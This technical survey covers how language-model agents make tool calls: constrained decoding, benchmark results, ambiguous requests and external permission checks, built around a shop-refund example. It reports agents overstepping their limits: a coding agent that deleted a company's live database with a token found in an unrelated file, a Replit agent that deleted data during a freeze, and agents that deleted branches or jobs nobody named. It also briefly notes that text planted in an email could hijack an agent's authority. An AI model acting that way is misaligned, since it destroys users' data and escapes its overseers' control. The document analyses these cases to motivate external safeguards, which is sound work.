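- Format constraints fix only the shape of the output, for example that it must be a JSON object with an answer field.
- Validity constraints also exclude values that cannot be right. If a puzzle asks for the last letters of four words, the answer must have exactly four letters.
- Reasoning constraints dictate part of the model's working, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

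The experiments used eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Constrained decoding consistently matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and expected format were held constant. Validity constraints gave the most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%. Reasoning constraints gave mixed results and lowered one model's score on competition maths by 6.6%. The validity gains come mainly from the last-letter puzzles, where the length of the answer is known in advance, and few business fields are so predictable.

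For Dana's refund, the runtime could use the lookup results as a validity constraint, allowing only 4417 and 4471 as order numbers. The model could no longer invent an order number, but it could still choose the wrong one.

Results on small models look much worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on puzzles and simple requests. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. For a program that needs valid JSON, the loss was only one percentage point, because just 12.0% of the unconstrained outputs were both right and usable. However, the share of outputs that were valid but wrong, which a parser would not catch, rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

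Ray's results for calendar calls are harder to explain. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote valid calls for all 200 requests even without schema enforcement, and 91.5% of them were correct. With the schema enforced, only 48.0% were correct. In nearly all of the failures, only the duration was wrong. For example, one user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model wrote 180.

A mask has no effect if it permits everything the model would have written, so something else must have differed between the two runs. The grammar may have been stricter than the validity check, for example by requiring a field order or spacing that the model would not have produced. The prompts may also have differed. The proof does not cover either case.

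Verma reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues about what causes the loss in performance. On 200 school maths problems, asking for JSON slightly improved two models' scores and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. An early run had suggested an even larger effect, but that was because a length limit cut off the model's reasoning before it reached an answer.

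These results suggest that removing invalid tokens is seldom the problem in itself. The losses seem to come from accompanying restrictions, such as a schema with no room for intermediate steps or a grammar that forbids the model's usual way of writing a right answer. A developer still gets all of these effects at once. Verma recommends comparing accuracy with and without enforcement on the model and schema that will be used. This comparison is worthwhile because the same change caused a loss of 1 point in one case and 25 in another.

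### What a schema adds to a tool call

Most of these experiments used maths and puzzles. The usual test for tool calls is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Each item has a request and one or more function definitions. In the basic categories, a checker splits the model's call into its function name and arguments and compares them with a list of acceptable values, without running the function. In the "multiple" category, the model chooses among two to four functions. In the "irrelevance" category, none of the functions fits, and the model should not call any.

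Verma ran three small open models on samples from BFCL, with and without an enforced schema:

| Model | Valid calls, without → with schema | Correct calls, without → with schema | Declined when no function fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 100% | 54.5% → 54.5% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% | 91.5% |

The schema added 0.0 points of accuracy where calls were already valid. Qwen3-8B gained 15.5 points of validity but only 5.5 of accuracy, and the accuracy gain probably came from calls that had the right content in a form the parser rejected. The remaining errors were in calls that would pass any schema check.

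A schema helps more when a model often writes malformed calls. Dang and Ermon tested Dream-7B, a diffusion model, on the Live part of BFCL. Their constraint raised its accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% when the software always took the most probable tokens. When the software instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, accuracy fell to 22.3% without the constraint, and the constraint raised it to 69.0%.

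Letting the model reason briefly before the call can improve its choice of function. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 200 tasks from the "multiple" category and varied how many tokens of reasoning it could write first. Accuracy was 44% with no reasoning, 64% with 32 tokens and 25% with 256.

Without reasoning, the model chose the wrong one of the available functions in 30.5% of tasks. With 32 tokens of reasoning, that fell to 1.5%, because the model usually began by working out which function it needed. With 256 tokens, it rose again to 28%, and in another 18% of tasks the model called a function that didn't exist. For example, when asked about the weather, the model chose the right function after brief reasoning but called `photosynthesis.process` after longer reasoning.

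A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family showed the same pattern, with 40.5%, 82.5% and 18%. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, also did best with 32 tokens, but with 512 it still scored well above its result without reasoning. All three are older models without special training in long reasoning, and Qi expects that models with such training may do best with much larger budgets. The result is therefore a reason to test the budget rather than fix it at 32 tokens.

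Qi also compared reasoning with enforcement. In one version, the model reasoned for 32 tokens, and the software then forced the function name to be an available one. In the other, a template made the model begin its reasoning by naming a function, without enforcement. The larger model scored 63.5% with the forced name and 83% with the template. The forced version never chose the wrong function, so all its failures were in the arguments. Qi suggests that inserting a name from outside disturbed what the model wrote next.

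### Declining to call a tool

Sometimes the model should make no call, as when Dana wants a refund for only part of an order. The last column of the table above shows how much models differ in recognising this. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were almost equally accurate when a function fitted the request, but when none did, Mistral made a call anyway in 54% of cases and Llama in 21%.

A schema can prevent the model from declining a request. If the grammar requires one of the names `find_orders` and `refund_order`, every response has to be a lookup or a refund, whatever the worker typed. To let the model decline, the developer has to add another option, such as the value "None" or a tool that asks the worker a question.

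Even when the grammar allows a model to answer "None", the model may do so less often than it should. Janghoon Lee tested this in *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) with three Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. Each request came in two versions, one with a suitable tool among the ten offered and one without. The prompt always included an instruction to answer "None" if no tool fitted, and the grammar always allowed that answer.

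For the smallest model in English, enforcement reduced correct refusals by 29.5 points, from 65% to 35.5%. It also made the model choose the right tool 17 points more often when there was one. If both kinds of error are equally bad, enforcement helps overall only when fewer than about 37% of requests have no suitable tool. For an agent that issues refunds, an unwanted call is probably worse than a missed one, so the threshold would be lower.

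Across the three models and two languages, enforcement clearly reduced correct refusals in four of six cases and clearly increased them in none. For the largest model, correct refusals fell by 8.8 points in English and did not clearly change in Korean.

Janghoon Lee also separated two effects that most studies combine, since a grammar determines both which tokens the model may write and where it has to stop. For the smallest model in Korean, making it stop after one line lowered correct refusals by 20 points, and adding the list of allowed names raised them by 19.5, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown almost no effect. Enforcement made the output readable but did not improve the model's decisions about when to refuse. Compared with the one-line version, it turned 698 wrong responses into correct refusals, and 545 of these had previously contained no readable answer.

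A schema can also prevent the model from calling tools at all, if the developer enforces the JSON format for the agent's final answer from the start. Li and colleagues found this problem in a working agent system and reproduced it with six open models on tasks that required a web search. The models called a tool in every run without the answer schema and in none with it. The one closed model tested, GPT-5.4-mini, was unaffected.

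The mask prevented tool calls because the answer schema required the response to begin with an opening brace, which ruled out the marker that opens a tool call. Neither more training nor the setting that makes a tool call compulsory helped, because the mask applies after the model has computed its scores. The models still had to fill in the required fields. One entered "Simulated Web Search Results" as background on a customer, and some outputs included a statement that a search was needed, but no search took place.

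If Dana's shop wanted a summary of each refund in a fixed format for its records, the same mistake would stop the agent from looking up her orders, and the summary might contain a made-up order number. Li and colleagues solved the problem by running the model twice. It can call tools in the first run, which has no answer schema, and then writes the answer under the schema in a second run with the tools switched off. Tool use returned to 100% and every answer still fitted the schema, but the method requires an extra run of the model.

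## Making the action mean what the user meant

Even a refund call that fits its schema can name order 4417 when the worker meant 4471.

### Errors that a schema lets through

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. One of them, ToolScan, sorts faulty tool use into seven types. An enforced schema removes the four that concern form: function names that don't exist, wrong argument names, wrong argument types and unreadable output. The other three remain: too few calls, repeated calls and wrong argument values.

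"Wrong argument values" covers mistakes with quite different causes, so it helps to divide the remaining errors more finely:

| Error | What it could look like in Dana's case |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The worker asks for a refund, and the model uses another of the shop's tools to send a new lamp |
| Wrong target | The model refunds order 4417 instead of 4471 |
| Wrong value | The refund tool has an amount field, and the model writes 62 instead of 620 |
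| Invented value | The tool requires a reason, and the model writes "damaged in transit", which nobody told it |
| Unrequested extra | The model refunds the right order and also emails Dana a discount code |
| Action where none was wanted | The worker asks whether Dana could get a refund, and the model issues one |

The types can overlap. A made-up order number is both an invented value and a wrong target. Separating them is still useful because the remedies differ. Better records can correct a wrong target, for example, but they can't supply a refund reason that nobody has given.

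Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *PluginEval*, made the most detailed recent count. They gave five models 3,000 requests in Chinese, covering 63 tools. For 2,500 of the requests, the model had to make every necessary call with the right arguments. For the other 500, a call was a mistake, because the request needed no tool, needed a different one, or went beyond what the tool could do. In this table, the first three columns are percentages of the 2,500 requests and the last is a percentage of the 500:

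| Model | Everything right | Necessary call missing | Wrong arguments | Call where none belonged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 17.7% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.8% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 33.2% |

A call to the wrong tool counted as a missing call, because the model never made the correct one. About half of the wrong arguments were dates and times, such as a range of days where the user meant a single day.

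The percentages are high because Xu and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They repeatedly ran the 500 negative cases through a reference model and made the ones it handled too easily harder. When they reweighted the test towards easy requests, GPT-5.4's rate of unwanted calls fell from 33.2% to 4.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on positive requests rose from 67.6% to 82.3%. A shop therefore can't take its own error rate directly from the table. The more general finding is that wrong arguments were about equally common in all five models, even though the models differed widely in how well they picked tools.

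*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) also found that inaccurate values were the most common fault, by a factor of four to five. But it checked model-written test scenarios, including the calls an agent should make, so its figure covers errors in test material rather than errors agents made while working. The closest recent figure for unrequested extras comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose agents, under deliberate pressure, overstepped their instructions in 19.2% of runs. Albayaydh and colleagues cite NoisyToolBench, a 2024 test of unclear instructions, in which models tended to make up a plausible value for a missing necessary parameter instead of asking for it.

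Many such errors do not show up in the log. In *SPRING-5*, Huang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 models 20 tools, each with one fault planted in its description. In 54% of the sessions that ended in a wrong answer, no tool had rejected a call, and the model had neither refused nor retried. The planted faults were unusual, but ordinary descriptions can matter just as much. In τ-bench, a test in which agents serve the customers of an online shop, the description of the order-lookup tool warns that order numbers begin with a "#". When Huang deleted that warning and its example, the tasks went from taking the ideal number of calls to taking 17.4 times that number, with each wrong answer counted as 25 calls.

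### How testers measure faithfulness

One way to test a call is to compare it with a reference call that people have checked, which shows exactly where the model went wrong. In the Berkeley leaderboard's basic categories, a program makes this comparison. Two arguments can mean the same thing in different notation, so Xu and colleagues used another model as the judge and told it to treat the reference call as the only standard. Three human reviewers agreed with the judge's verdicts 94% to 97% of the time.

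Strict comparison with a reference call also carries over any mistake in the reference. Huang found a group of items in the Berkeley test whose answer key requires a nickname for a database server, although the published schema has no such field. Neither of the models in that study got any of these items right. Strict comparison can also fail a call that would have served the user equally well. *BioTool* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares what the calls return. In its tests on biomedical databases, it counts separately how often a call runs and returns data, and how often the data match the reference exactly. A refund of either lamp would pass the first count, because either call would run and return data.

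For agents that change data, testers can instead compare what the database contains at the end of the task with what it should contain. After Dana's refund, order 4471 should have the status "refunded" and nothing else should have changed, however many lookups the agent made. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, use both methods in a simulated company where 11 agents work in six departments. They compare each agent's calls with a reference sequence and take snapshots of the databases before and after to confirm that the actions took effect.

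The snapshots are useful because an action that matches the user's request can still fail. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. One agent typed a WhatsApp greeting and clicked where it saw the send button, but its own status window was on top, so the click landed there and the message was never sent. In 119 of the 335 failures, the software did the wrong thing without stopping. Shao and colleagues excluded reports that blamed an ambiguous prompt, so these failures come from the tools rather than from misread requests.

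Checking the final state also misses some errors. It doesn't show that the agent read another customer's file along the way, and it shows a second, unrequested refund only if the tester compares the whole database, not just the entry for order 4471.

An agent may also pass a test once and fail it the next time. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, puts an agent in conversation with a simulated customer and measures consistency with a score written pass^k. This is the probability that the agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. If testers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, their estimate for that task is

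pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successful ones. With three successes in four attempts, pass^1 is 3/4 and pass^2 is 3/6.

Two agents that both succeed in 90% of attempts can differ widely in pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed. An agent that fails at random has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, while one that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth has a pass^8 of 0.90. The shop could send the tasks that the second agent always fails to a person, but it couldn't know in advance when the first agent would fail. Another score, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but not a shop that has already paid out money.

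Benchmark scores vary between runs too. Huang cites an audit of tool-calling benchmarks in which scores on one benchmark ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 runs. The automatic evaluators' verdicts also differed from those of expert reviewers on 18.5% of the tasks the experts checked. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore not reflect a real difference in ability.

### Resolving vague references from records

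Many requests that a colleague would understand are too vague for a program. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (Wessner, Meuser and colleagues, June 2026) studies such requests to a university's IT help desk, where people ask for access to "our gitlab" without saying which of several code servers they mean. In the paper's system, a language model receives the request along with records of the organisation's users, roles, devices and services, then writes an access rule.

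In the main example, user 101 from one lab writes, "I need to do experiments with the robot arm." The records list a "Robot Arm Controller", service 107, which belongs to another lab and runs on port 8000. The model has to connect the request to that entry and write a rule that lets user 101 reach service 107.

Wessner and colleagues call such a rule an intent and define it formally. An attempt to use a service is a list of attributes r = (a₁, …, aₙ), such as who is asking and for which service. An intent is a pair (σ, δ). The selector σ = (S₁, …, Sₙ) contains one condition for each attribute, and

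σ matches r if and only if Sᵢ(aᵢ) = true for every i.

The decision δ is 1 to permit the matching attempts and 0 to deny them. For the robot arm, the correct intent is:

```
user = 101, service = 107, port = 8000, protocol = 6 (TCP)
decision = 1
```

A condition can also accept several values, a range of times, or anything. Because the result is short, a person can quickly compare it with the request. The people responsible for the two labs must approve it before it takes effect.

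For the test, network experts devised 50 scenarios. The researchers worded each one at three levels of vagueness and in three writing styles, which makes 450 requests. The clearest wording includes every identifier. The middle level uses ordinary descriptions such as "our gitlab server". The vaguest only implies what should change, as in "gitlab is not working". An answer counted as correct only if it equalled the expected intent. These are the results for four of the 17 models, with a small network of 252 users, devices and other entries:

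| Model | All requests | Identifiers given | Ordinary descriptions | Change only implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.9% | 100% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5:122b | 95.8% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| LLaMA3.3:70b | 83.3% | 98.7% | 78.7% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 45.3% | 84.0% | 29.3% | 22.7% |

Three of these models were almost perfect when they only had to copy identifiers into a rule. The differences appeared when they had to work out what a phrase referred to. The writing style, including whether the request contained a distracting sentence, made no measurable difference.

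Wessner and colleagues tested three models on networks of up to 2,591 entries, with all the records in the prompt. As the networks grew, the performance of GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5:122b hardly changed, but that of LLaMA3.3:70b fell below 20%.

The remedy was to show the model only the relevant part of the network. The software converts the request and every record into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with more similar meanings. It picks the users, devices and services whose embeddings are closest to the request's. Then it adds whatever these refer to directly, such as the device that hosts a service, because models made mistakes when such links were missing. With this filter, LLaMA3.3:70b stayed above 80% and the best result was 98.7%. In the largest network, a GPT-4.1 request cost 2.9% of what it had before.

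The filter must not be too narrow, because a model can't choose a record it never receives. The four nearest entries of each kind included everything necessary in more than 97.5% of cases, and the nearest 28 did in all cases. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and a newer model may handle long records better, but filtering would still reduce cost.

The researchers also ran one scenario 100 times in each of two wordings. When the request asked for access for Vincent Parks "from his PC to the server for code deployment", GPT-4.1 was right 99 times, but Qwen3.5:122b named a different server in 73 runs. The other wording mentioned a lab technician who had written programs on his PC and wanted to deploy them. Qwen was right 78 times, while GPT-4.1 left out the restriction to that PC in 60 runs. Those rules were valid and named the right person and server, but they would have let the technician connect from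 any device, which was more access than the request called for.

Each of the 450 requests has one right answer that the model can find in the records, because Wessner and colleagues left out requests that nobody could solve. Dana's request would have been left out, since the shop's records show two lamp orders but not which lamp broke. A better search would not help the model identify the right order.

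### Asking or acting

When the records leave several possibilities open, the agent can pick one or ask. It should ask if a question costs less than the best available guess. Let P(m) be the probability that the user meant m, C(a, m) the cost of taking action a when the user meant m, and q the cost of a question. Assume that the right action costs nothing and that the answer settles the matter. The agent should then ask whenever

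q < minₐ Σₘ P(m) × C(a, m),

where the right-hand side is the expected cost of the cheapest guess.

For Dana, suppose that the two lamps are equally likely to be the broken one, that the shop never gets a mistaken refund back, and that a question takes up a dollar's worth of the worker's time:

| Choice | Cost if 4417 broke | Cost if 4471 broke | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 4417 | $0 | $80 | $40 |
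| Refund 4471 | $620 | $0 | $310 |
| Ask | $1 | $1 | $1 |

Asking costs far less than guessing either order. Refunding 4417 without asking would cost less only if the agent's confidence in that order were above 98.75%, and refunding 4471 only if it were above about 99.8%. If the shop could reverse a mistaken refund for $5 of staff time, 80% confidence would be enough for either order. The confidence needed to act without asking therefore depends heavily on whether someone can undo the action.

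The agent also needs the option of asking. With the same numbers but no way to ask, an agent that only minimised the shop's losses would refund 4417 even when it was 88% sure that the other lamp broke, because a mistake with the $620 order costs so much more. It would often refund a lamp that it believed to be intact.

The probabilities are hard to estimate in practice. A developer might run the model several times and treat agreement between the runs as confidence. This would have failed in the Vincent Parks example, where Qwen3.5:122b settled on a wrong server in 73 of 100 runs. A second model would have given a different answer, showing that the choice was uncertain. Wessner and colleagues suggest comparing models this way, though their evidence comes from a single scenario. In Dana's case, a fixed refund flow that makes the worker choose between matching orders needs no probabilities.

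A question to the user is also more useful when it distinguishes between the possible orders. The user will say yes to "Shall I refund Dana's broken lamp?" even if the model has selected the wrong order. The answer to "Which one broke, the $80 lamp or the $620 lamp?" identifies the order to refund.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify Before Executing*, trained an agent to choose between asking and acting in 3D design. Its users might say "reconstruct this object" without supplying a picture, or ask for changes to a chair without specifying which parts to keep. One component decides whether to go ahead or seek clarification. Others summarise the conversation, write the code for the design tools, and put the questions into words. In training, each conversation earned a reward of

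V − λK,

where K is the number of turns and λ is a penalty for each turn, much like q above. V scores the final call between 0 and 1. It is zero if the agent chose the wrong type of task, and otherwise it is the average score of the parameters.

In tests on 620 scenarios that began with an ambiguous, incomplete or mistaken request, the agent succeeded in 60.4% of single-step tasks and 43.3% of multi-step tasks, more than twice the rate of earlier systems.

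Part of that lead comes from the test's design. A model played the user and revealed important details only when the agent asked about them, so an agent that never asked had little chance of succeeding. Since every scenario started from a faulty request, the results don't show how often the agent would ask needless questions when a request was already clear.

A shop would also need to change the reward. If a refund call contained a customer, a currency and an order number, a call with only the order number wrong could refund the wrong lamp and still earn two thirds of the full score.

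Agents in real use have made this kind of guess. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked its coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and it can exist on the user's computer or on a server that a team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their computer.

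In another case, a user said "cancel my job". The agent looked up the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name, and tried to delete it. That job might have belonged to somebody else.

Both agents had run a lookup before choosing, just as the model does in Dana's case. They could have shown the user what they had found, which would have taken a few seconds. In the branch case, the agent could instead have deleted only the local branches that were also on the server, since the user could download those again, and then asked about the rest.

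Anthropic separates overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes, where it misjudges what an action will affect. For example, an agent might mistake a shared branch for its own. The expected-cost rule does little to prevent such mistakes, because an agent that is confident the branch is its own estimates almost no risk in deleting it and has no reason to ask. Something outside the model has to catch the error, such as code that looks up the branch's owner or a person who approves the action before it runs.

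### What developers tell models to do with unclear requests

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. As an example of a misunderstood task, the April 2025 version describes an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

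OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models which take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. A new subsection on context explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

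Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the central passage of the update, which says that a model should neither follow instructions only literally nor privately decide what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might react to overlooked consequences and can point these out, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. If it suspects the worker would regret refunding the $80 lamp, it should say so and not switch to the other order on its own.

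In Mowshowitz's summary, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover every reading if possible, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. A model can answer both meanings of an ambiguous question, but covering both readings of Dana's request would mean refunding both lamps. Covering every reading therefore suits answers better than actions, unless the agent can safely take the action twice.

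Mowshowitz thinks the new version is similar in substance to the old one. He mainly criticizes the added examples, many of which have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. He also regrets that users can now override the principle on controlling and communicating side effects, which is directly relevant to extras the user didn't request.

Models don't always follow published guidance. In tests that predate the reorganisation, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those figures cover all aspects of behaviour, including tone and personality, so developers can't tell from them how often the models handle unclear requests correctly.

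Anthropic's counterpart is its constitution for Claude, which, as Mowshowitz notes, puts more weight on character than on rules. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who wants better flow in an essay, for example, probably doesn't want its content rewritten. When Claude works alone on a long task and waiting would seriously delay the work, the constitution encourages it to find a way to ask its question while it keeps working, or to make choices that people can see and reverse. According to the constitution, a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action, which is close to the expected-cost rule in words.

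Anthropic gives stricter instructions to the separate model that checks Claude Code's actions in auto mode. Under these instructions, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order. Anything the agent chose by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A coding agent could hardly work under that last rule, because it constantly has to choose files the user never named, so Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without this check.

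The shop's developer can be more specific than either company, because the shop has few tools and the developer knows the consequences of each mistake. The developer could instruct the model that if more than one order fits a refund request, it must list them with their prices and ask which one the worker means, and then run Dana's request 20 times and count how often the model asks.

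## Deciding permission outside the model

A developer can instruct a model to request approval before it refunds anything, and the model will usually comply. Because it sometimes doesn't, many systems let the model only propose an action, and a separate program decides whether to allow it. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of models that help manage computing services. In most of the designs, the model interpreted requests and suggested changes, while other components commonly had the authority to approve and execute them.

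*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for this division. Training can make a model propose fewer unauthorised actions, which leaves less for the separate program to catch. But a trained model complies only with some probability, and nobody can verify its behaviour for every possible input. The model also leaves no record of its decisions for an auditor to inspect.

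### An instruction that failed

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the software for testing, when it had a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It needed an API token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of authority, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. A single command deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups.

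The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). Customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Railway later restored the data, as it confirmed to Live Science for *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive git commands that the user had not requested (git is a program developers use to track versions). Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that limits belong in the services that carry out the commands. His explanation of why the agent acted as it did relies heavily on an apology it wrote when he questioned it, which Futurism does not consider wholly reliable. The evidence for the token and the command is stronger because Railway also describes them.

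Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing the volume if someone had deleted it through the website, but the API deleted it immediately. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, but that the website didn't make clear which kind to choose, and the easiest route produced a token for the whole account. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

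The rule in the prompt mentioned only git commands, so a program that enforced it literally would also have allowed this deletion. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have stopped it, and a delay would have given Crane time to undo it. Neither safeguard depends on what the agent reads or how it interprets its instructions.

Fortune (2025) reported a similar case from July 2025, in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. These cases show that an agent that is technically able to delete a database may do so despite its instructions. They don't show how often instructions fail, because agents that obey them don't make the news.

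### Principles from older systems

Engineers worked on this problem long before language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles, two of which apply directly to agents. Complete mediation means the system checks authority on every access to every object. Least privilege means every program and user has only the privileges necessary for the job. According to the commentary *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, complete mediation is the core of access control today.

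Railway did check the token when the delete command arrived. The main failure was therefore that the token violated least privilege, because it was made for managing domains but could also delete databases.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a problem that can remain even when each program has only the privileges it needs. It arose at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. According to EPFL's summary, the billing file was in the same directory, and a user named it as the output file.

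The compiler overwrote the billing records. UT Austin's lecture notes *Confused Deputy* explain that the compiler had authority from both the user and the administrator. The user had no right to change the billing file, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler had that right.

An agent can make the same mistake. Suppose a trainee at Dana's shop, who isn't allowed to issue refunds, asks the agent to issue one. If the payment service checks only the agent's account, and that account can refund any order, the refund goes through. Text planted in an email that the agent reads could exploit the same authority.

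The check therefore has to consider the person's authority as well as the agent's. If W is the set of actions that the worker may take, and G is the set that the shop allows the agent to take, an action a may run only if

a ∈ W ∩ G.

When an agent passes part of a job to a second agent, the second agent should have no more permissions than the first, and usually fewer. For example, a second agent that only looks up orders doesn't need permission to refund them. Surapani and colleagues call this narrowing by its established term, attenuation.

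### Decision, enforcement and credentials

Security engineers distinguish the program that decides whether to allow a request from the one that carries out the decision. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* defines the policy decision point as the component that checks a request against the rules and returns a permit or a denial. The policy enforcement point then allows or restricts access. In Dana's shop, the policy engine would be the decision point and the runtime the enforcement point.

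Amazon's policy service for agents can record its decisions without blocking any calls, in a mode called LOG_ONLY, or block calls, in a mode called ENFORCE. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* recommends starting with LOG_ONLY on live traffic. The shop could use this mode to find out which legitimate refunds a new rule would stop.

Enforcement also fails if the agent can bypass it, so the model must not have access to credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that other services accept). If the payment token is in the prompt or in a file the agent can open, the agent can send its own request to the payment service, and the runtime never receives a call to check. The agent at PocketOS reached Railway this way, using a token from a file.

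In a safer arrangement, the runtime keeps the token and attaches it to a call only after the policy engine allows the call. The model writes `refund_order` and an order number and never receives the token. Surapani and colleagues also discuss issuing authority only when a particular action needs it, so that no powerful token remains available between tasks.

A narrow token limits the damage, but each call still needs to be checked. OAuth, a common standard for giving an application limited access to someone's account, divides permission into scopes such as `email.send`. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an ordinary scope like this doesn't specify the recipient or the task the user wanted the email sent for.

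### Checking both lamp orders

AWS's announcement *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts agents' calls to tools and checks them against rules before they run. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions, and a company's security team can change them without editing the agent's code.

An example in AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* allows one named user to process refunds below $500. A version for Dana's shop could look like this:

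```
permit (
  principal in Role::"support",
  action == Action::"refund_order",
  resource
)
when {
  context.agent == "support-agent" &&
  resource.price < 500
};
```

The principal is the person or program to whom the shop has given authority, in this case the support worker. The resource is the order. Before asking the policy engine, the runtime collects five facts:

| Question | Where the runtime gets the answer | Order 4417 | Order 4471 |
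|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | The agent's own login | Support agent | Support agent |
| On whose behalf? | The worker's login | Support worker | Support worker |
| Which operation? | The model's call | `refund_order` | `refund_order` |
| Which object? | The model's call | 4417 | 4471 |
| Which amount? | The order database | $80 | $620 |
| **Result** | **The policy engine** | **Allow** | **Deny** |

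For order 4417, every condition holds and the engine allows the refund. For order 4471, the price condition fails. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the shop doesn't need a separate rule against large refunds. After a denial, the runtime can send the case to a supervisor, and a second rule can permit refunds that a supervisor has approved.

Cedar also has `forbid` rules, which override every `permit`. The shop could use one to block refunds on any order whose charge the bank has already reversed. The engine would then refuse the refund even if a supervisor had approved it by mistake.

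Whether a refund limit works depends on where the rule gets the amount. In AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, the rule allows refunds under $1,000 and reads the amount from the tool call. In the tutorial's tests, a $500 call is allowed and a $2,000 call is denied. This is safe if the tool pays exactly the amount in the call. But suppose the shop added an amount field to `refund_order` while the tool still refunded whole orders. A call with order number 4471 and an amount of 80 would pass the check, and Dana would receive $620. Surapani and colleagues warn against basing such decisions on facts supplied by the model that the rule is supposed to control.

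The check works as intended in both columns of the table, but it still allows the wrong refund because none of the five facts records which lamp broke. If the shop kept damage reports with its orders, the rule could require one, and the engine would block a refund for the intact lamp. Such a rule works only when the records contain some evidence of what the user meant.

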